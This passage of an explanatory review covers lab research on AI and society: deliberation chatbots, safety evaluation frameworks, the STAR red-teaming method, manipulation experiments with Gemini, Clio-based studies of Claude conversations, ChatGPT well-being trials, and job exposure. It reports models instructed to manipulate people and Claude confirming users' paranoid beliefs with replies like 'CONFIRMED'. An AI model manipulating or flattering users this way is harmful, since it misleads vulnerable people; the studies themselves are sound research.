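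A newer DeepMind experiment uses AI only to prepare people for discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they believed, what they actually knew, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and still others watched an unrelated video.

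Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions than the video groups, according to a standard index that covers reasons, respect and attempts to build consensus. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of chatbot groups did better than the average video group. The benefit came from groups that contained people on both sides. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them.

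The chatbot and the main judge of discussion quality were the same language model, Gemma 4. The judge scored what people wrote to each other, but people may have picked up habits from the chatbot that the judge scored highly. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another Google model and had humans check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. People who used the chatbot mostly changed their opinions during their private session with it, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be neutral, but if people make up their minds while talking to it, any failure to be neutral is more likely to steer them.

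### Sending an AI in your place

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round, so researchers have asked whether an AI representative could do this for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models at Google DeepMind to write opinions and criticisms on behalf of particular people. They argue that a representative is good enough if the group's final decision is worth as much to everyone, on average, as it would have been had the person taken part, even if the representative doesn't copy the person's words. This is a sensible standard for testing a voting system, but it doesn't measure what the person might have learned by taking part.

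Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tried the idea on a public website. The team came from outside the labs, although one member, Michiel Bakker, had helped lead the Habermas Machine study. An agent interviews its user, stores a description of their views, and can then join debates without asking the user. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed statements, and may propose one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method, a ranked voting method, to pick the winning statement, and updates the result whenever an opinion or ranking changes. At the time of their report, the site had 159 agents and 140 debates.

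The agents' opinions were too alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote without first interviewing their users about the topic had an average similarity of 0.745. With an interview, the average was 0.649, but only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer descriptions of users didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems were just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views influenced the opinions. If agents give similar answers in a debate, the result could easily look like a public consensus.

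Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement and concluded that statements that represent everyone well tend to be too vague to act on. Their evidence on how well the statements represent everyone is shaky. When two AI judges compared a more specific statement with a standard one from each agent's point of view, one judge preferred the specific statement in 26% of the clear cases and the other in 87%.

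Users can correct anything their agent writes, and the site emails them every week with something to check, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. When a user corrects their agent's description of them, the change affects only future debates. The user has to find and edit each opinion the agent has already submitted.

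## How do the labs test models for harm to people and society?

Whether a chatbot's wrong answer hurts anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next. A sociotechnical evaluation therefore tests an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's three-layer framework for such tests. Capability tests examine what the model can do, human-interaction tests examine what happens when a person uses it, and systemic-impact tests examine how widespread use affects society, the economy or the environment.

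### One piece of bad advice, tested three ways

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to bring down a toddler's fever, and it suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children.

To test capability, researchers might ask the model 1,000 questions about children's medicines, some of which could be designed to provoke mistakes, for instance by claiming that a doctor had already recommended aspirin. Doctors would then mark the answers. If 20 were dangerous, the error rate would be 2%. That rate is useful and fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't show how many parents would give their child the aspirin.

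To test human interaction, researchers could show parents the bad answer, ask what they would do next, and then explain that the answer was wrong. The experiment would measure intentions instead of injuries, because it can't ethically put children in danger. Some parents would read the packet or ring a pharmacist, and others would trust the chatbot. If two chatbots had the same 2% error rate, one could do much less harm if it also told parents to check with a pharmacist and most parents did.

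A systemic-impact test would measure whether more children end up in hospital, people trust doctors less, or false advice spreads to websites read by people who have never used a chatbot. The results would depend on local conditions, since bad advice does less damage where people can call a nurse for free. Some harms, such as the distorted beliefs in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, are too rare for a small experiment to detect but could be large in total.

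Researchers can work on all the layers at once, for example by forecasting a model's economic effects before its release. At every layer, they have to make sure the test measures the harm they care about. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon", which isn't an obviously harmful association.

### Which tests were missing?

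Weidinger and colleagues also collected every relevant test that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most of the tests measured only capability. About 75% covered only text, four tests covered audio, and none covered video. Tests were especially scarce for leaks of private or dangerous information, for loss of human autonomy, and for social, economic and environmental harm.

Testing had gaps even for the harms with many tests. Of the 83 tests the survey found for offensive content and unfair portrayal of particular groups, 14 covered the link between gender and occupation, and few covered age, religion or disability. The number of tests is a poor guide to how well researchers understand a harm, because one good test may be more informative than ten bad ones. But if no test exists, nobody is measuring the harm, at least in public.

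*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was a more systematic follow-up. The researchers searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the labs' model documentation, and invited other researchers to send in tests. They reviewed more than 200 tests published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and found the same three gaps: too few tests for several harms, too few that involved people or society, and too few for anything other than text.

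This makes it less likely that the gaps in the first survey came from its informal method. But all 13 researchers behind the first survey also worked on the second, which used much the same categories and ended only two months later. The second survey is better evidence about 2023, but it doesn't cover what has changed since. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, still called the existing tests insufficient.

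Google DeepMind chooses what to test in two ways, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Its researchers try to foresee how a model could cause harm, and they monitor incidents involving systems already in use. Incidents provide firmer evidence, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

### How STAR directs its testers

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers who choose their own targets tend to repeat the attacks they know, so some weaknesses get hundreds of attempts and others none. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that gives testers more specific instructions.

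A computer program writes each instruction by filling in a template with up to five items:

- the safety rule to make the model break
- how aggressive the attack should be
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chooses
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target

One tester might have to get the model to produce a stereotype about Black women while asking for entertainment and using a low level of aggression. Because the program varies the items at random, researchers can compare how the model treated different groups without collecting more conversations.

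Two people then rate whether the model broke the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and explain their reasons. If the conversation targeted a particular group, the raters normally belong to that group. Medical professionals rate conversations about medicine, so a doctor would judge the aspirin answer. When the two ratings are at least two points apart, a third person reads both explanations and adds a rating, also with reasons. The researchers keep all three ratings so that a minority objection isn't lost in a vote.

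In January 2024, 313 people produced and rated 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. To test whether it mattered that raters belonged to the targeted group, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. Raters from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39% overall and 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the real gap is probably about five points rather than 15. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes.

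Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had written. This suggests that the two groups were partly applying different standards, so the choice of raters affects what counts as a failure. Whether testers belonged to the group they were targeting made no significant difference to how successful their attacks were.

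STAR also found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests for race and gender could have missed this, because neither made a significant difference on its own.

STAR covers an area well once somebody has decided to test it, but it doesn't show which areas matter most to users. Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR's conversations with real ones that users had flagged for undesirable model behavior. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of STAR's. Hate speech may still deserve more attention than a bad recommendation, because it can do more damage each time. STAR is also mainly a capability test, despite the care its designers took over people, because the raters judge what the model wrote and not its effect on anyone.

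### Can a chatbot change what people believe and do?

Persuasion experiments belong to the human-interaction layer. Early ones compared AI with human persuaders. In Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024), people rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, changed ratings about as much as arguments by human writers did.

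OpenAI tested how much the voice version of GPT-4o could shift people's political opinions, with more than 3,800 participants. According to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and AI audio clips shifted them 78% as much as human ones. Almost none of the AI's effect remained a week later.

Google DeepMind has since run a larger experiment that also measured people's behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance through false urgency, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can examine.

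Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In the British policy experiment, for example, one question was whether police should use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

1. The comparison group turned over cards with written arguments and didn't talk to an AI.
2. A second group had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them. Its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.
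3. A third group talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

The cards favoured one side too, so the study compared one-sided reading with one-sided conversation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

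The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI told to persuade | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
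| Investment: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effect was largest for investments, where the odds of switching sides were about 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. It was weakest for health, where only the manipulative model got significantly more people to switch than the cards did, and neither model significantly changed how many people gave up money for a supplement. That is mildly reassuring about the aspirin case, although the health cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive on the subject. Preferring one made-up sleeping tablet to another is also very different from making a decision about a sick child.

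Telling the model to manipulate people made little difference to how many switched positions on policy and investments, but it did change the model's behaviour. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, compared with 8.8% for the model told only to persuade. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, but this doesn't show that they backfire, because the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

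Much of the effect may therefore have come from ordinary argument, or from having a conversation at all. The experiment can't separate the two because no participants talked to a neutral chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing an investment may have helped people engage with its details, which would be a benefit rather than a harm. Still, counting manipulative phrases alone would have been a poor way to tell which model changed more minds.

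The count of techniques is uncertain because another language model did the counting, and it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health questions, even though fewer of them strengthened their original opinion. A lab that tests only in Britain and America could easily misjudge the risk elsewhere.

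Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so their results don't show whether the changes lasted. They also acknowledge that experiments on one person at a time only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies.

### Why is harm to society so hard to measure?

The persuasion experiment worked because the researchers could stop a third of the participants from using the chatbot. They can't keep a third of a country from using a popular model, and once the model is available everywhere, there is no similar society without it to serve as a comparison.

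Researchers can sometimes estimate a chatbot's effects by comparing places where access to it happens to differ. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and others that did this with activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But places without access usually differ in other ways too, so researchers have to make strong assumptions about what would have happened without the chatbot.

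Timing also makes these harms hard to test for. If chatbots weaken people's trust in doctors, the change may take years, and the model that started it will probably be obsolete by then. Labs that test before release can still change the product, but they have little real use to examine. If they wait until after release, they have more evidence but less chance of preventing harm. Pilot studies in one hospital or business are a compromise, though their results may not hold when everyone uses the system. For example, medical schools might change what they teach if every clinic used a chatbot, which a pilot in one clinic wouldn't show.

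Society also changes for many reasons at once. Suppose a country has about 50,000 hospital admissions a year for medication errors, and the number normally goes up or down by 2,000 from year to year. If chatbot advice caused another 500, researchers couldn't detect the increase from the total. They would need to know which patients had asked a chatbot, what it had told them, and whether they would have made the same mistake anyway.

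OpenAI researchers have forecast which jobs involve tasks that language models could affect, and Anthropic has used records of real conversations to estimate how often a potentially harmful pattern occurs across its service. These records cover far more people than an experiment does, but they leave out people who never use the product.

Other methods remain proposals, as far as the labs' published work shows. The 2023 framework suggests tracking public trust in the media as AI systems spread, and measuring how much false AI-generated material reaches the public. It also suggests staged releases. A lab could offer a new health feature in randomly chosen regions first and compare their hospital records with those of regions that don't have it yet. This would temporarily provide the missing comparison group. Only the company that controls the release could easily arrange this, and it would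 have to delay part of its launch and get access to health records. People in the waiting regions could also use a competitor's chatbot, which would make the feature's effect harder to measure.

Weidinger and colleagues assign capability tests mainly to the companies that build models, and human-interaction tests mainly to those that turn models into products. They think governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact because they have a public duty, expertise and a longer view. That is sensible for hospital admissions or employment, where governments hold the data, but a government would also need the companies' records of conversations to connect bad advice to hospital admissions.

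## What do records of real conversations show about AI's effects on users?

Usage data are records of real conversations or tasks that a company holds from people using its product. They offer the closest available view of how chatbots affect people, but they contain a lot of private information, and no team could read millions of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a method Anthropic uses to address both problems. Claude reads the conversations, and researchers read only summaries of what large groups of conversations have in common.

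### From conversations to summaries

Clio works in six steps:

1. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in one or two sentences that leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
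4. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group, along with some from neighbouring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Because nobody has to choose the categories in advance, Clio can find things that nobody thought to look for. For example, it exposed a network of accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

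The third step protects people with unusual problems but also hides them. Suppose Clio analyses 10,000 conversations and keeps only groups with at least 50 conversations from at least 25 accounts. These numbers are invented, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, also uses 50 conversations as an example threshold.

| What users wanted | Conversations | Accounts | Do analysts see it? |
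|---|---|---|---|
| Fix computer code | 6,200 | 3,900 | Yes |
| Get help with homework | 2,400 | 1,700 | Yes |
| Get advice about a partner | 1,288 | 900 | Yes |
| Write letters about one flooded building | 70 | 4 | No, too few accounts |
| Confirm that strangers are sending them secret signals | 42 | 38 | No, too few conversations |

The threshold rightly excludes the flooded-building group, because a description of it could easily identify the tenants. But it also excludes 38 people who may be losing touch with reality, whom a study of harm most needs to find. A sample ten times as large would probably contain about 420 such conversations, enough to meet the threshold. Researchers can also have Claude search for a particular problem first and then group only the conversations it flags, so that rare cases aren't outnumbered by conversations about homework.

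When Anthropic uses Clio to catch people who misuse Claude, it turns off the threshold and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts.

### How far can one trust the summaries?

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 fake conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on fake conversations about harmful subjects, partly because Claude was evasive about them.

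Claude both wrote and sorted these conversations, so real ones may be harder to sort. In a better test, people read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations on several subjects, which left some of the subjects out.

Clio's privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation. That fell to 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final descriptions contained any. A model did the scoring, and it correctly scored about 98% of a separate set of test examples. But Clio uses a similar model to remove private descriptions, so both could miss the same private details. The test also looked for accidental leaks, and it is harder to stop someone who deliberately tries to extract a particular user's secrets.

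### What Claude appeals to

Several of the same researchers then studied the values Claude expresses, meaning the considerations it appeals to when it gives advice or opinions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with about 700,000 conversations from one week, kept the roughly 308,000 that called for judgement as well as facts, and identified 3,307 different values in them. The most common were practical, such as helpfulness and professionalism, and many others depended on the subject. For instance, Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events.

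Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. It's hard to say whether 28% is a good result, because most people's values are decent enough to support, but a model that flatters users would support them too. The study also covers only what Claude said, and users may well ignore its advice on, for example, healthy boundaries.

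### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as emotional, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Users' language became slightly more positive over the course of emotional conversations, but this doesn't show that they felt better afterward.

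Sharma and colleagues looked for three more specific harms in 1.5 million conversations. They illustrate these with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could falsely convince this person that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could pressure them into putting the economy before wildlife, against their own values. Or it could write their letter to the council, which might not express their views.

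The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the overall average greatly understates the risk for people who ask Claude about their relationships. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or suicidal thoughts.

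Users mostly asked for this. When a conversation risked leaving a user with false beliefs, Claude was usually agreeing with something the user already suspected. It invented facts much less often. Some users described ordinary events as proof that their family or the government was spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated. In other conversations, users asked Claude to write their messages to a partner, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next one.

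Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Several regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because they could count only people who revealed the problem in the same conversation.

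Conversations in which users adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their values got fewer. The higher ratings make sense because people who have been misled don't know it. Training a model on user ratings could therefore make it more likely to mislead people.

Anthropic doesn't train Claude on raw ratings alone, so the researchers tested one of the models it uses to score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the model's scores didn't favour such answers or do much to penalise them.

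The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the new models may not have caused it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if a better model makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers will complain, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of rated conversations even if nothing about them has changed.

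### A trial with 981 people

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined an analysis of more than 3 million conversations with a survey and a randomised trial. The trial made the study better able to investigate cause and effect.

The researchers analyzed the conversations with 25 automatic classifiers. Each uses a language model to answer a simple question, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or whether the user seemed lonely. The researchers compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most power users had hardly any emotional conversations. For a small number, though, some classifiers were positive in more than half of their conversations, so an average across all users would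 reveal very little about them.

Phang and colleagues followed the same accounts over time, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. Most of the power users' habits changed little over the three months, but a few users became more emotional and others less so. The records didn't show why, since someone who starts confiding in ChatGPT may be responding to the chatbot or to something else in their life, such as a divorce.

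The trial lasted 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people who signed up finished it. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a voice with a warm and engaging manner, or a voice with a more distant one. They also randomly assigned each person one of three daily tasks: talk about something personal, something practical, or anything. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

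Voice mode is the clearest example of what a randomized trial can add to conversation records. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 real conversations, most of the classifiers were positive three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned who got a voice, they found no clear evidence that hearing one makes people more emotional. The most likely explanation for the difference in the records is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice mode. A company that looked only at its records might have redesigned the voice to no effect.

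The effects on well-being are harder to interpret. At the end, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. But people who used the distant voice a lot socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. Adjusting for time could also hide part of the effect of the voice, or produce an effect that isn't there, because the version people got may have affected how long they used it. The engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

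Participants who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and socialised less. The trial can't show that heavy use was the cause, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the required five minutes, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. The link was also weak, with time spent accounting for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed.

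On average, participants finished the month less lonely, though they also socialised less. It isn't clear that ChatGPT contributed to either change, since everyone in the trial used it. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again. That seems the most important improvement, because without such a group the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is good or bad for people. MIT's separate report on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers more than 300,000 messages from the same 981 people, but more messages don't make up for the missing comparison group.

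### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
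|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first two rows show how many people depend on ChatGPT to respond well at a dangerous moment. They don't show that ChatGPT harmed anybody, because any group of 800 million people will include a great many in crisis, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it. The third row is different because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but even that attachment may be a symptom of loneliness rather than a cause.

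These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's higher figure of one in 300 for severe vulnerability. OpenAI counted users per week, while Anthropic counted conversations and used a definition that covers far more than psychosis and suicide.

### What could be wrong with these numbers?

Language models did nearly all the labelling, and even a small error rate can make a count of rare cases very inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues' model labelled about 760 of every million conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. If it wrongly gave that label to one in every 2,000 harmless conversations, about 500 of the 760 would be mistakes.

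The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of severity. But a "moderate" conversation labelled "severe" would count as a success on that test, so it is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate. There were also errors in the other direction, because the first screening step missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right. The differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the rates, since labelling errors would have to be much more common in conversations about relationships to explain the gap between 8% and less than 1%.

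Each study also covers only one company's users. People who choose Claude may differ from people who choose ChatGPT, and the two chatbots respond differently. OpenAI's classifiers were limited to English, so they missed many ChatGPT users.

Strauss and colleagues complained in 2025 that Clio covered only people who use Anthropic's app, not businesses that use Claude through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The results in the Clio paper do exclude all business customers. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic to look for misuse but did not publish those results. Its Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for at work, has included API traffic since September 2025, which partly addresses the complaint.

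They haven't met it for effects on users, because the studies of emotional use and weakened judgement both covered only Claude.ai. If another company built a companion app on Claude, its customers wouldn't appear in either study, even though they might be the people most likely to become attached.

Outsiders can't check any of these results by rerunning the analysis. Both companies published the instructions they gave their labelling models, so anyone can apply the same tests to other conversations, and researchers have released public collections of chats. But people seem to use chatbots differently in those collections. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on one of them, a large share of the conversations were requests for help with an image generator. Repeating the study on that collection would test the method, but not whether Anthropic's figures are right. Researchers would need Anthropic's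 own data for that, and a 2026 pilot has given some of them access.

Even with full access, they would see only the conversations. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether a user who planned to confront a neighbour did it, or whether someone who asks Claude about every decision is losing the ability to decide alone. Anthropic's research agenda lists the second question as an open one. Researchers could start by asking consenting users how things turned out a month or a year later. OpenAI has done part of this by linking about 400 people's survey answers to the labels on their conversations, and found that those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it. But OpenAI surveyed them only once, so it can't say what happened to them afterwards.

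## What have the labs measured about AI and work?

The conversation records that Anthropic and OpenAI use to study false beliefs and loneliness also contain a lot of ordinary work, and both companies have used such records to study how AI is changing jobs. OpenAI's first estimates, from 2023, were instead judgements about which tasks a language model could speed up.

### How exposed is a translator?

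Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored American occupations for exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which listed 19,265 of them. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 separately sorted the work into three groups:

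- **Directly exposed:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality.
- **Exposed with added software:** a chatbot alone couldn't do this, but software built on top of the model could.
- **Not exposed:** neither would save that much time, or the quality would suffer.

The main exposure score is the share of tasks directly exposed, plus half the share exposed with added software. The half weight reflects the extra investment the software would need.

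Interpreters and translators had one of the highest scores from the human raters, at 82.4%. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks in each group, but its scores would fit an occupation with 17 tasks, of which 13 are directly exposed, two are exposed with added software, and two are not exposed. Tasks that need the software count as half, so the score is (13 + ½ × 2) ÷ 17, or 82.4%. If the software didn't exist, the score would be 13 ÷ 17, or 76.5%. If those tasks counted in full, it would be 15 ÷ 17, or about 88%.

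Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how much the added software counts. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had over half their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% did when the software counted in full.

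The ratings are also rough. For 81% of tasks, people and GPT-4 agreed on whether the model alone would halve the time needed. But each said yes for only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Their ratings matched better when added software was counted too. The human raters knew a lot about language models, but most didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to.

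Even perfect exposure scores wouldn't be enough to predict job losses. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when companies would adopt the technology, and their scores don't distinguish between tools that help workers and those that replace them. Suppose an agency's ten translators produce 1,000 pages a week, and AI doubles each translator's output. If clients still want 1,000 pages, the agency needs only five translators. If lower prices lead clients to order 2,000 pages, all ten keep their jobs, and at 3,000 pages the agency has to hire five more.

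### From a conversation to an occupation

Anthropic's Economic Index measures what people ask Claude to do. Its first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., February 2025), used Clio to match a million Claude conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database. Because the database has so many tasks, Claude matched each conversation by working down a tree, from broad groups to narrower ones to a single task. Each task belongs to an occupation, so the researchers could add up the conversations for each occupation.

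Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of the conversations with Claude, although they employ only about 4% of American workers. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in three-quarters or more. In physical therapy, for example, people used Claude for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

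A conversation about an occupation's tasks can come from someone outside that occupation. A request to translate a rental contract is classified under interpreters and translators, whether a translator or a family going on holiday makes it. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, 42% of conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal. So heavy use of Claude for translation doesn't show that translators use it heavily, though it might mean that they have lost some customers.

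Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations into five patterns. Two are automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, and three are augmentation, in which the user and Claude work through the task together. The examples here are invented.

| Pattern | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Translate this contract into French |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The file still won't open, and here is the new error message |
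| Task iteration | Augmentation | Good start, but make the second clause less formal |
| Learning | Augmentation | Why does French law have no exact word for "trust"? |
| Validation | Augmentation | Check my translation for mistakes |

In the first report, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation. The researchers couldn't see what happened outside the chat window, so a translator's request for a draft would count as automation even if the translator then spent the afternoon correcting it. For this reason, they suggest the true share of augmentation may be higher.

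### Is Claude taking over more of the work?

The Index now has more than a year of figures, but its methods have changed too often for them to form a clean series.

| Report | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Change of method |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | Covered only free and Pro accounts |
| September 2025 | About half | Added API traffic, where 77% of use was automation |
| January 2026 | 52% | Added five measures, including how often Claude succeeds |
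| March 2026 | 53% | None that affects this figure, apparently |
| June 2026 | No overall figure | Replaced seven-day samples with continuous ones and classified Claude's outputs |

The September figures come from Anthropic's report, and those for January and March come from PPC Land, a trade publication. In the table, Claude.ai use shifts towards automation during 2025, then slightly back. These figures exclude most of the work that people hand over completely, which increasingly takes place in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. If users move their most automated work to Claude Code, the Claude.ai figures won't show it.

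Anthropic's March report found that automation had decreased sharply in API traffic. PPC Land attributes the decrease to how workflows are classified, which seems more likely than businesses starting to supervise Claude more closely. Claude Code had become a large part of API traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests that the Index labels separately.

The line between automation and augmentation may also have moved. The first report's example of a feedback loop was a user who kept pasting in error messages from a program. The June 2026 report's example is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the first report's definitions, that looks more like task iteration, which counts as augmentation. It may be a poor example, but a classifier that applied it literally would label more conversations as automation even if users' behaviour hadn't changed.

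The share of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks rose from 36% in the first report to 49% in January 2026. This also looks like rapid growth, but the later figure is cumulative. It counts every task that has appeared in any of the reports, so it can hardly fall, and it barely changed in March.

The seven-day samples also added some noise. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students being on holiday during the February sample. Work made up about 46% of conversations in both samples.

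### Why ChatGPT's figures look different

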